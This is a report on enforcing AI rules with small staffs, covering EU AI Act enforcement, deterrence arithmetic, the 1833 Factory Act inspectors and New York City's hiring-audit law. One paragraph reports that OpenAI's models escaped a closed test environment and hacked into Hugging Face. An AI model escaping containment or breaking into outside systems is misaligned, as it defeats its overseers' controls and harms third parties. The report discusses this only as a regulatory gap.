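# Enforcing AI rules with too few inspectors for too many deployers

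## The shortage of inspectors and what it means for AI rules

Enforcing AI regulation means finding out whether organisations that build or use artificial intelligence meet their legal duties, and acting when they do not. Public authorities have few people for this work. The problem is an old one in regulation. Under the Factory Act of 1833, the British government appointed four inspectors for the country's textile mills. Later regulators coped with small staffs by using registers, selective inspection, easily checked rules, penalties, self-reporting, hired auditors and help from industry. AI regulators are now trying several of these methods.

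The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies in 27 countries and places most of its duties on developers and deployers. A developer builds an AI model or system (EU law uses the word "provider"). A deployer uses an AI system in its own work, as an employer does when it screens job applicants with one. Just before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the two enforcement units at the European Commission employed 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Six weeks earlier, only nine of the 27 countries had appointed all the authorities the Act requires. Deployers are much harder to count, because any employer, bank, school or public office in the EU may be one and may not know it.

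### Who enforces the EU AI Act

The European Commission and national authorities share enforcement of the AI Act. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), calls this a "hybrid enforcement model". The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has sole charge of the rules for general-purpose AI models. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 3, can perform many tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. National market surveillance authorities, which check systems already in use, are responsible for most other AI systems. They have wide powers on paper. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can monitor systems remotely, obtain a developer's documents, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties.

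According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office also handles AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office is therefore responsible for a chatbot that a model developer sells under its own name, but if a software firm builds a chatbot on the same model and sells it to a bank, the national authority is responsible. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, covers the AI systems that those institutions use.

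Published staff figures for the AI Office vary, mostly because they count different things. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The larger number includes people who promote AI research and innovation and do not work on enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the safety unit in late July. Politis's count of 71 covers both the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, so it is the best available measure of enforcement staff in Brussels.

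The European Commission plans to add about 40 enforcement posts over the course of 2027, according to its recruitment call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The posts are for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, on contracts that start at one year and can run to six in total. They depend on budgets still under negotiation, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment. McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) reported an expansion of 38 people as enforcement began. These are probably the same posts, in which case much of the new team will start work well after enforcement began. Full recruitment would bring the two units to roughly 110 people. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short item on a Czech technology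 site.

Member states are further behind. They had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, including one market surveillance authority to serve as a single point of contact. In March 2026, Marcelin found contact points for eight of the 27 states on the Commission's list. In April, the list had eight entries, three of them marked as awaiting a final national decision. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, published a fuller count on 17 June 2026. Nine states had appointed both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, the body that approves the private organisations that certify some systems before sale. Another twelve had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Six had neither authority: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. In Germany, the bill to empower the Federal Network Agency still had to pass both chambers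 of parliament.

Even the count of nine is open to dispute. The institute includes Denmark because a law in force since August 2025 names the Agency for Digital Government as coordinating authority. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report of 6 August, stated that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) gives a larger number. Its database lists 72 oversight bodies in 30 European countries, 41 of them market surveillance authorities. Some of these were missing from the Commission's lists because official notification lags behind national law. But the database also lists AI regulators for Austria and Belgium, where the Future of Life Institute had found no appointment in June, so some entries may be bodies that are only planned.

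An appointed authority also needs people who understand AI. *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026) describes how Poland planned for this. Most countries are spreading the work over existing regulators (France intends to involve 14), but the Polish government feared that its agencies would compete for the same few specialists, so it proposed a single new commission. Under budget pressure, a February 2026 draft moved the commission's support staff into the Ministry of Digital Affairs, whose policies the commission is supposed to oversee independently. Poland's lower house passed the law in June. Either approach has a drawback, since a central body has to learn about hospitals, banks, schools and police forces, while a bank supervisor already knows banks but may employ nobody who can examine a model.

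### Which duties apply, and when

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, the part of the AI Act that matters most for deployers. A system is high-risk if an error in its use can seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. The regulation's preamble gives two reasons for amending the Act, late technical standards and late national arrangements for governance and certification, so the authorities' slow start contributed to the delay.

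The table combines the dates from Politis and the Commission.

| Applies from | Rules | Who must comply | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Eight banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work | Developers and deployers | National authorities, with the AI Office for its own share of systems |
| August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content for general-purpose models; risk management for the most advanced | Developers of those models | AI Office |
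| 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must disclose that they are machines; deepfakes need labels (developers of systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the labelling rules) | Developers and deployers | National authorities, with the AI Office for its own share |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Developers and deployers | National authorities, with the AI Office for its own share |
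| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring, education and credit | Developers and deployers | Mostly national authorities |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Developers and deployers | Mostly national authorities |

The same regulation weakened a duty that had applied to nearly every deployer. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they need only take measures to support that knowledge. For an employer that screens applicants with software, the demanding obligations are still a year away. National authorities have that year to hire. The quiet of 2026 is not evidence of how well deployers will comply in 2028.

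In the United States, states and cities have acted separately. Four laws matter most here:

- New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. Its enforcement record is the best early test of an AI rule aimed at deployers.
- California's SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.
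- New York State's RAISE Act covers large frontier developers above the same revenue line, from 1 January 2027.
- Illinois's SB 315 also covers large frontier developers from the start of 2027, and will oblige them to hire independent auditors from 2028.

The three state laws apply to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. An official could list these companies from memory. Only the city's law covers organisations that officials would have to find.

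### Few frontier developers, many deployers

An authority that oversees frontier developers knows their names and can write to all of them. The AI Office did something close to this when it sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers, reports that developers whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm, received additional questions.

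Such an authority lacks understanding of the models it oversees. The developer knows far more than any official about how its model behaves and which tests it ran. The relevant skills are also rare. The Commission's recruitment call asked for specialists in areas including interpretability, sabotage of training data, biological and nuclear risks, and loss of control. An incident in July 2026 illustrated the difficulty. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Although the firm was known and the facts were serious, it was unclear whether the AI Office could act, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised New York Times reporting on that gap and on the shortage of technical knowledge in Brussels.

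Deployers are hard to supervise mostly because there are so many of them. Checking whether one employer gave applicants the required information and keeps the required records may be simple, but an authority must first learn that the employer uses a system the rules cover, and then repeat the exercise across an economy. The European Data Protection Supervisor has an unusually easy version of this task, since the EU's institutions are a closed group that it already supervises. Even so, Wiewiórowski (2026) told members of the European Parliament in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* that his office relied on a voluntary survey to learn which potentially high-risk systems the institutions used. It also asked them by letter to look for banned practices and report back, and none reported any. That result depends on how well the institutions searched, and a national authority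 would not even know which private companies to ask.

The effect of extra staff depends on their skills. Ten people who can analyse a model's inner workings might transform the oversight of frontier developers but make no visible difference to deployers. Inspectors who can check hiring records would be of little use inside an AI laboratory, but ten of them would add a few hundred visits a year.

### Inspections, audits and model evaluations

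Inspection, audit and evaluation are different activities, though people often use the terms for any check on an AI system. It matters which one a law requires.

An inspection is a check by a public official with legal powers to enter premises, demand records or run tests. The organisation cannot refuse, and the official can investigate a suspicion even when it leads to matters the organisation would rather not discuss.

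An audit is a check of an organisation or system against a stated standard, usually by a private body. For example, an auditor might use a formula set in law to compare a hiring tool's selection rates for men and women. The standard makes the work repeatable and lets people outside government do it. It also limits what the audit can find. If the standard covers sex but not age, a tool can pass even though it rejects older applicants. The organisation being audited often chooses and pays the auditor.

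A model evaluation is a set of tests that measure what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For instance, testers may give a model a series of hacking tasks and record how many it completes. The result describes the model under test conditions. It does not show whether a company that uses the model has trained its staff, or whether anyone reads the complaints.

Model evaluation and inspection can overlap. The Commission wants its new technology specialists to evaluate models themselves, and an evaluation that an official runs under legal powers is part of an inspection. A developer that tests its own model and publishes the scores may run identical tests, but no official has chosen or watched them.

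### When breaking a rule pays

A small staff can influence far more organisations than it visits if the others expect a visit and fear its result. Economists describe this with a simple condition on four quantities. The inspection probability, p, is the chance that a given organisation is inspected in a year. The detection rate, q, is the chance that an inspection finds an existing violation. F is the penalty for a violator who is caught, and g is what the organisation gains in a year by violating the rule, such as the money it saves by skipping tests and record-keeping.

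A firm that violates the rule keeps g and loses F with probability p × q. On average it ends up with g − p × q × F. A firm that complies gains nothing and loses nothing. So a firm that weighs only money will comply if

p × q × F ≥ g.

The left-hand side is the expected penalty. Since its three terms are multiplied, a very low value for any one of them can make the penalty small even when the other two are high. Suppose one authority examines every frontier developer every year but finds only one violation in fifty, because its staff do not know what to look for. Another finds every violation at the deployers it visits but visits only one in fifty. If F is the same, so is the expected penalty. The first authority needs better tests and better people, and the second needs more visits or a better way of choosing them.

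The condition leaves out several influences on whether firms comply. Many firms obey rules because they agree with them, or because customers and staff would object if they did not. Others break rules without knowing that the rules apply to them, so no penalty can deter them. Firms also have to guess at p and q, so they respond to the chance they perceive. The condition is most useful for a firm that knows the rule, dislikes it and can calculate whether to comply.

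A hypothetical agency with 20 inspectors, each completing 50 inspections a year (about one a week), can do 1,000 inspections a year. It is responsible for 50,000 deployers. If it draws a new random sample each year, a deployer's annual chance of inspection, p, is 1,000 / 50,000, or 2%. The agency would inspect a given deployer once every 50 years on average, and a deployer would have an 82% chance of going a decade without an inspection (0.98^10).

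If an inspection finds half of the violations that exist, q is 50% and p × q is 1%. A deployer that breaks the rule every year will then continue for an average of 100 years before the agency catches it. For compliance to be cheaper, the penalty must be at least 100 times the yearly gain. A firm that saves €10,000 a year by skipping its obligations would need to face a penalty of €1 million.

Hiring alone does not solve the agency's problem. Doubling the staff to 40 raises p to 4%, or one visit in 25 years. Visiting each deployer every five years would take 200 inspectors. These figures also assume that the agency has counted its deployers correctly. If there are really 100,000, p is only 1% with the current staff. If the agency oversaw ten frontier developers instead, two inspectors could visit each company ten times a year. That would raise p to 100%, and the expected penalty would depend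 on what the inspectors could recognise during a visit.

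## How four inspectors enforced the British Factory Act of 1833

Britain had laws on factory work for three decades before it paid anyone to enforce them. The Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802 relied on justices of the peace, local gentlemen who served as unpaid magistrates. Each year the justices in every county with mills had to appoint two visitors with no connection to the trade. A visitor could enter a mill at any time, check whether its owner obeyed the law and report in writing.

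Justices in many counties appointed visitors at first. But appointments declined, the visitors rarely reported, and more and more owners stopped registering their mills, according to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*. Sir Robert Peel, who had promoted the act, was one of the few who kept registering. A second act, in 1819, also failed to provide adequate inspection, according to The Peel Web's *The Factory Question*.

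The visitors of 1802 failed despite having the legal power to enter mills. They had little reason to use it, since the work was unpaid and probably unpopular with their neighbours. In the 1833 Act, Parliament blamed the evasion partly on the want of officers "whose special Duty it was" to enforce the law, and it created four salaried inspectors.

The workers' movement for a ten-hour day expected little of the inspectors. Lancashire cotton workers wanted a legal limit on the hours a mill's engine could run. The *Leeds Intelligencer*, a newspaper sympathetic to the movement, predicted that the inspectorships would be "a nullity" and serve mainly as jobs for the government's friends (Hutchins and Harrison, *A History of Factory Legislation*, 1911).

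### What the inspectors could do

The 1833 Act covered textile mills that ran on steam, water or other mechanical power. It banned work by children under nine, except in silk mills. Children under 13 had to attend school and could work at most 48 hours a week, a limit phased in by 1836. Workers under 18 could work at most 12 hours a day and not at night. Estimates of the number of mills range from about 3,000 to 4,000, an average of 750 to 1,000 for each of the four inspectors. UK Parliament's history of the Act uses the higher figure and calls the early inspectorate far too small for the task.

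The *Factories Act 1833* gave the four men an unusual combination of powers. Section 17 let them enter any mill at any hour of the day or night while it was working, question the people inside and take evidence on oath. Under section 18 they could make rules that bound every mill owner. Such a rule took effect seven days after its second weekly appearance in a local newspaper, as if the inspector had delivered it to each owner by hand. The inspectors also had to order each mill to keep a register of the children it employed, with their sex, hours of attendance and absences through sickness, and they could read and copy it at any time. They could require an owner to send them information, which might save a journey.

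Section 34 allowed an inspector to try offenders himself. The forms printed with the Act included wording for a conviction based on what the inspector had seen ("upon my own View"). Owners could not appeal, except against a conviction for forgery. An inspector could therefore write a rule, enter a mill at night, find a breach and fine the owner, usually between £1 and £20.

Four officials with such powers could easily have made and applied different rules. Section 45 tried to prevent this by requiring each inspector to keep minutes of his visits and report to the government at least twice a year. All four also had to meet at least twice a year to make their rules and practice as uniform as they could. Parliament also learned from the reports what mills were like inside. Hutchins and Harrison thought bad factory law came more often from ignorance of working people's lives than from reluctance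 to improve them, and they credited the inspectors with reducing that ignorance.

The Act also had serious gaps. Under section 19 the government could appoint superintendents to help an inspector, but they could not enter any part of a mill "used for manufacturing Processes". A superintendent could read the register in the counting-house but could not go into the spinning room to check it against the children working there. An AI official under the same restriction could read an employer's hiring records but not test the software that ranked the applicants. Section 35 gave whoever brought a complaint only 14 days from the offence to notify the owner in writing. Until that notice arrived, an owner who repeated the offence owed only one penalty.

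### Horner's rounds in Lancashire

Leonard Horner became the best known of the early inspectors. He was a geologist and former linen merchant from Edinburgh who had spent four unhappy years as head of the new University of London. He owed his appointment to friends in the governing Whig party. He inspected mills in Scotland until 1836 and then in Lancashire, the centre of the cotton trade, until he retired in 1859. He had to pay his travelling costs out of his salary of £1,000 a year.

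In Lancashire, Horner told owners what the law required before he looked for breaches. He published an extract from the regulations in the *London Gazette* and local newspapers, with specimen pages for the registers and time books, and sent a circular letter to every manufacturer. *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (Cawood, 2020) reports that he then inspected 596 mills in five weeks and began prosecutions against 114 owners. That is about 20 mills per working day, so his superintendents probably made many of the visits. He explained in a letter of August 1836 that a great many people were breaking the law grossly and that only "some good examples" would stop them.

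At that pace, a Lancashire mill's chance of inspection was far higher than the 2% a year in the example of 20 inspectors and 50,000 deployers. Detection was the harder problem, since a visit could easily miss a breach. Horner's report of January 1839, reproduced in The Peel Web's *Inspectors of Factories*, describes a girl he noticed at a mill near Bury. Her certificate, dated August 1836, gave her age as 13, but her father, a spinner who employed her as his assistant, admitted that she was still 11 or 12. She had worked 12 hours a day for more than two years, and earlier visits had missed her. Horner supposed that she had been absent or hidden, because news of an inspector's arrival spread quickly and offenders then did all they could to avoid detection.

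The case also shows how hard it was to tell who had broken the law. Spinners often hired and paid their own child assistants, and Horner believed that the owner of this mill did not know the girl's age. Surgeons certified the ages of mill children, but the surgeon who had signed this girl's certificate could not explain it. Horner suspected that someone had obtained the certificate by fraud.

Horner told a parliamentary committee in 1840 that competition between manufacturers discouraged illegal night work, because a rival could see the lights in a mill's windows. Neighbours could not tell how many hours a particular child had worked, but workers inside the mill could, and several of Horner's most striking cases came from their reports. In 1849 a sub-inspector found nothing wrong on a visit to a mill at Earby. That night a worker sent an anonymous tip, and the sub-inspector then discovered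 under-age children hidden in the latrines.

The small staff that inspected mills also had to spend time supplying the statistics by which Parliament judged the law. In August 1838 the House of Commons asked for figures on the workers and engines in every factory. One of Horner's four superintendents did nothing else for more than a month, and Horner expected him to need almost as long again to finish. Horner and the other three spent a considerable part of the last quarter of 1838 on the same task.

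### When Horner prosecuted

Horner took only a fraction of the breaches he found to court. In *Leonard Horner*, Martin describes an "informal principle of minimal prosecution" that Horner shared with the other inspectors. When an offence was minor or hard to prove, such as a faulty age certificate or a missing notice, he used his personal influence and asked the owner to promise to fix it. He prosecuted more readily over working hours, but only if persuasion looked hopeless or the owner had broken an earlier promise. He made these decisions himself rather than leaving them to his deputies.

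This seems inconsistent with the 114 prosecutions of 1836, and with the comment of Henry Ashworth, a leading mill owner, that Horner fined people in every town and did not spare even the most respectable. The most likely explanation is that the prosecutions made promises more reliable, because an owner had more reason to keep a promise to an inspector who had recently taken his neighbours to court.

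Horner's restraint came partly from a background he shared with the manufacturers. He had been in business for 25 years, and he ate breakfast and dinner with the larger manufacturers on his tours. But Martin argues that sympathy with employers does not fully explain his restraint. He had to go on working with owners, workers and ministers who wanted different things from him, and the wording of the law left owners many loopholes. A prosecution also depended on witnesses whose jobs the accused controlled. If it failed, every owner in the district learned that the threat of prosecution was weaker than it looked.

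### The magistrates

Although the Act let inspectors try cases themselves, Horner took his most prominent ones to magistrates. Hutchins and Harrison say that the judicial power had become an embarrassment to the inspectors in their proper work, presumably because an inspector who had discovered an offence did not seem impartial in judging it. Magistrates were not reliably impartial either, since many of those in the cotton towns were manufacturers.

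In June 1837 Horner prosecuted the Ashworth family's firm at Bolton for many breaches, including employing children without age certificates. He probably chose the firm because it had a good name and Henry Ashworth belonged to his social circle, so a conviction would show that nobody was exempt. The owners sat alongside the four magistrates, who dismissed three charges on technical grounds, convicted on three others and imposed the minimum fine, £3 in all, plus £2 11s in costs. Cawood concludes that paying such sums was cheaper for the firm than ceasing to employ the children. In the Rochdale district, people called the customary small fine the "sovereign remedy".

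Horner prosecuted the Ashworths again in May 1840, for employing a child under 13, and produced a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted the offence. The magistrates agreed that Horner had proved his case but acquitted the firm under a clause in section 31 that excused offences that were neither wilful nor grossly negligent. They fined the child's father 20 shillings.

Not all magistrates behaved like this. Those at Bury fined a firm 20 shillings in 1843 and held the owners responsible for what their overseers had done. In 1849, however, Horner complained that magistrates had supported him in only one of seven prosecutions. If six out of seven prosecutions fail, the average penalty per prosecution is a seventh of the usual fine, no matter how often the inspector visits.

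### What changed in 1844

Parliament revised the system in the Factory Act of 1844, which Horner helped draft. The table compares the text of the 1833 Act with Hutchins and Harrison's account of the 1844 Act.

| Subject | Act of 1833 | Act of 1844 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tried cases | An inspector or a single magistrate | Two magistrates, neither of them a factory occupier or an occupier's father, brother or son |
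| Who made detailed rules | The inspectors | The Secretary of State |
| Where deputies could go | Offices and schoolrooms, but not manufacturing areas | Factories and factory schools |
| Time limit for complaints | Notice to the owner within 14 days | Two months |
| New factories | No duty to tell the inspector | Occupiers had to notify the inspector |
| Fines | £1 to £20 for most offences, and less at the court's discretion | Higher |

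Under the 1844 Act, the inspectors gave up the power to make rules and judge cases. In return they gained deputies, now called sub-inspectors, who could watch people at work. This was probably a good exchange for such a small staff, because each deputy's visit could now uncover more. The inspectors lost less rule-making power than it appears from the table, since the Act adopted many of the regulations they had written. The Act also gave all young workers and women the same mealtimes and tied working hours to a public clock.

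The courts remained a problem even after Parliament barred mill owners and their close relatives from hearing factory cases in 1844, since other magistrates could still sympathise with the owners. Horner won only one case in seven in 1849. In 1850 he demanded that the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, condemn magistrates who had refused to convict an owner for leaving high machine shafts unfenced, but Grey did not.

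Staff numbers rose slowly at first. By Martin's count, the inspectors began with eight sub-inspectors and had 15 by 1845, 20 in 1864, 35 by 1868 and 55 in 1878. Staff grew faster after 1864, but the sub-inspectors also had many more workplaces to visit, because Parliament extended the law in the 1860s from textiles to most other manufacturing. Martin concludes that there were never enough sub-inspectors.

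### Bribes, hospitality and politics

Some of Horner's early deputies were corrupt or idle. Cawood found that many of them probably owed their posts to the Home Secretary's patronage rather than Horner's choice. John Heathcote was slow to hand over fines he had collected, and Charles Trimmer appeared to be pocketing some. Daniel Webster had twice persuaded the Home Secretary to transfer him, and he already had a reputation for favouritism when he joined Horner's district in 1839. Within a year, his superiors found that he had taken money from mill owners. His replacement did no work and claimed two weeks' wages when he was dismissed.

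Horner responded with written instructions and better pay. In August 1837 he told his superintendents never to accept any part of a fine, although the Act allowed a court to give half to whoever brought the complaint. He also told them to let people know that they gained nothing from a prosecution. In 1844 he persuaded the government to pay their travel costs and an allowance of 12 shillings when they stayed away from home, so they had less need of a mill owner's money or hospitality. Inspectors and sub-inspectors later gained government pensions.

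Regulators can be captured, meaning they drift towards serving the firms they oversee, without taking bribes. In the early years, the inspectors stayed with mill owners and borrowed their carriages. James Stuart, who took over Scotland in 1836, preferred what he called "remonstrances" to prosecutions. He lobbied ministers to reduce fines that his colleagues had won in court and defended owners who employed children in relays, a shift pattern that made their hours almost impossible to check. Contemporaries often suggested that he was open to bribery or social influence. Martin calls him "lax and possibly corrupt".

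Stuart also used the duty to keep practice uniform for his own ends, arranging meetings of the inspectors when Horner was away so that they could settle possible breaches more gently than Horner would have allowed. The Act required the four men to confer but put none of them in charge, and a mill in Scotland could still face much weaker enforcement than one in Lancashire. The government did not appoint a chief inspector until 1878. By then two of Horner's successors, Alexander Redgrave and Robert Baker, had spent years fighting over seniority.

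Ministers could weaken enforcement without changing the law. In August 1849 Grey's office told Horner it was "inexpedient" to prosecute owners for employing young people in relays. Horner asked whether he was to stop interfering with such owners. Grey then said he had no intention of limiting the inspectors' discretion. He evidently did not want to give a direct order that he would have to defend in public.

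In 1855 the manufacturers formed an association under Henry Ashworth's presidency, accused Horner of a "vindictive spirit" and petitioned Grey to dismiss him. Grey reprimanded Horner for provoking them but kept him in office. Cawood sees this as an early sign that outside lobbying could not remove a British civil servant from his post. But the standard Horner had set depended heavily on him. Within a month of his departure, the remaining inspectors proposed to stop collecting reports of minor accidents, which he had wanted to keep collecting.

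### Success or tolerated crime?

Historians have disagreed since the 1970s about how to interpret this record. The sociologist W. G. Carson argued that the inspectors met so much lawbreaking among respectable employers that they came to treat it as a normal part of business and not as real crime. On this view, everyone learned from the warnings and token fines that overworking a child was a lesser offence. Peter Bartrip and P. T. Fenn replied in 1980 that the inspectors had made sensible use of very limited means. A warning took much less time than a day in court, so an inspector who wanted the most compliance from his time would prosecute rarely.

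A. E. Peacock reopened the argument in 1984 with an article that judged the prosecutions of 1833 to 1855 a success. Bartrip (1985) challenged that judgement in *Success or failure?*, while Nardinelli (1985) suggested an explanation for the success in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts*. Peacock (1985) replied in *Factory Act Prosecutions*, asking whether the two sides shared a "hidden consensus".

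Part of the difficulty is that success in court does not show how many mills obeyed the law. In 1894, about sixty years after the Act, courts dismissed only 75 of 3,220 factory cases (about 2.3%), according to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates. But an inspector needed a senior colleague's consent to prosecute, so weak cases never reached a magistrate. The low dismissal rate shows that the inspectorate chose its cases well.

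The number of prosecutions doesn't show how many mills break the law, because it also depends on how many of those mills inspectors visit, how often a visit reveals the breach, and how often inspectors prosecute the breaches they find. Suppose that 800 mills in one district break the law, and inspectors visit them all, detect a quarter of the violators and prosecute a tenth of those. In another district, 200 mills break the law, and inspectors visit them all, detect half and prosecute a fifth of those. Both districts record 20 prosecutions, although the first has four times as many offenders.

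Even counting the cases is difficult. The National Archives' *Reports of Inspectors of Factories* reproduces six entries from the inspectors' list of prosecutions for 1862, five from south Wales and one from Burnley. The six employers had illegally employed a total of 22 people, mostly young workers kept on after the permitted hours. In five cases the inspector pressed one charge and dropped the rest once the employer had paid costs. In the sixth he dropped all the charges on the same terms. A historian could count these entries as six offenders, 22 offences or five fines.

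The fines in the same entries ran from £1 to £3 and totalled £8, while the legal costs came to more than £11. The legal bill was often the larger part of the punishment. The Ashworths' £3 fine in 1837 and the 20-shilling fine at Bury in 1843 fall in the same range. These cases are too scattered to give an average, but the fines were all near the bottom of what the 1833 Act allowed.

Evidence from outside the courts is more informative but patchy. Horner told the parliamentary committee of 1840 that probably nine-tenths of mills kept to the 12-hour limit for young workers. By 1843 he was reporting a good deal of illegal overwork in the same age group. Both statements rest partly on visits that mill owners expected, so he may have been too optimistic in 1840.

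Wages provide evidence of the law's effect that does not depend on what inspectors saw. A witness told another parliamentary committee in the late 1830s that the pay of children old enough to work a full day had recently risen from 2s 2d to 4s 8d a week. The committee also heard of many evasions. But the spinners paid these wages out of their own earnings, and they would have had little reason to pay double for older children if they could have safely kept using younger ones. Trade conditions may explain some of the rise, but it suggests that the law affected hiring at a time when inspectors regularly lost in court.

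The evidence suggests that mills largely obeyed the rules that outsiders could check, such as the ban on night work, but were much less likely to obey the limits on younger children's hours. The inspectors may also have mattered more for writing later laws than for enforcing the first one. *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875* (1982) cites several historians who give inspectors a leading part in Victorian reform, including the growth of their own powers.

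Ontario had a similar experience with its own factory act, which passed in 1884 and took effect in 1886. The act provided for a single inspector and exempted workplaces with fewer than 20 people. It set severe penalties for endangering workers, up to $500 or a year in prison, but Tucker (1988), in *Making The Workplace 'Safe' in Capitalism*, found that the inspectors rarely used their legal powers and relied on persuasion instead.

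Tucker accepts that Ontario gave its inspectors far too few resources, but does not think this explains their conduct. Some inspectors believed that careless workers caused most accidents, that employers took their responsibilities seriously, and that both sides had the same interest in safety. They therefore tended to accept whatever was normal in an industry, even when it was plainly dangerous. Tucker thinks persuasion failed largely for this reason. Horner's warnings had a firmer basis, because the British Act fixed ages and hours in numbers, whereas Ontario's law required owners to fence machinery only "as far as practicable". Ontario inspectors had to decide for themselves what that meant, and a larger staff with the same beliefs would have given the same advice to more factories.

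## Finding out who is covered by the rules

Leonard Horner never had to search for the mills in his Lancashire district, because a cotton mill usually had a chimney, a steam engine and a stream of workers at its gate every morning. He could write to every manufacturer before he set out. Someone who walks past an office today cannot tell whether the firm uses software to score job applications. The firm's own managers may not know, since vendors build AI features into recruitment software that the firm may have bought for other reasons.

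An authority without a list of deployers cannot draw a random sample of them or calculate how likely each one is to be inspected. If the authority does not know a firm exists and nobody complains about it, the firm has no chance of being inspected, so its expected penalty is zero however large the fine.

### What New York City requires of employers

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces New York City's Local Law 144, had no list of who the law covered. The city council passed the law in November 2021. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, after the department had published two drafts of the detailed rules and then a final version.

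The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) allows an employer to use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how often it gives them an above-average score. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, with the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must tell candidates who live in the city what the tool will assess. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Violators can be fined up to $1,500 a day.

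These duties apply only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The agency's rules limit that phrase to three cases: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on the rule-making which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

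Suppose two banks buy the same program, which gives each job applicant a score. The first bank bases 40% of its decision on the score and 30% each on the CV and an interview. The second gives all three equal weight. The first bank must commission an audit every year, but the second has no duties under the law, because the score does not outweigh the other criteria. Applicants would notice no difference. Many employers probably never set weights, since a recruiter can look at the score and the CV together and form an impression.

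Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it, and it does not have to report its decision to anyone. Reid Skibell, a lawyer, told Law360 that an employer can "sort of unilaterally opt out" by deciding that the law does not apply.

### What a missing audit means

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested the law in *Null Compliance* a few months after enforcement began. They trained 155 students at Cornell University to search for audits and notices as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students checked 391 employers in October and November 2023. Only 18 (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) a notice to applicants. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

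These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven reasons a search might find nothing. The table compares each with the text of the law and the city's rules.

| Possible reason | Does the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes |
| It uses one but has decided that the law does not apply | Only if it applied the three tests wrongly |
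| It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for results | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It notifies applicants by email or post | No, but this explains only a missing notice |
| It posted the documents where the students could not find them | Possibly, since the rules require a "clear and conspicuous" place |

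Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. They also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Any of the 23 may have been right, but nobody outside the firms could check.

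The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops, warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. Some of the missing audits almost certainly exist, because several auditors in a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish it. A published audit that shows a disparity could help a rejected applicant sue, and lawyers may advise that the city's fine is the smaller risk.

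A longer search found more audits but did not remove the uncertainty. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. An industry survey had found that more than 98% of these companies use software to manage applications. That software often includes automated screening, but not always, so the gap between the two percentages does not show how many companies broke the rules. For 25 reports dated 2023, the researchers found only 13 follow-up audits from 2024. The other employers may have stopped using the tool, skipped the annual audit or taken it down.

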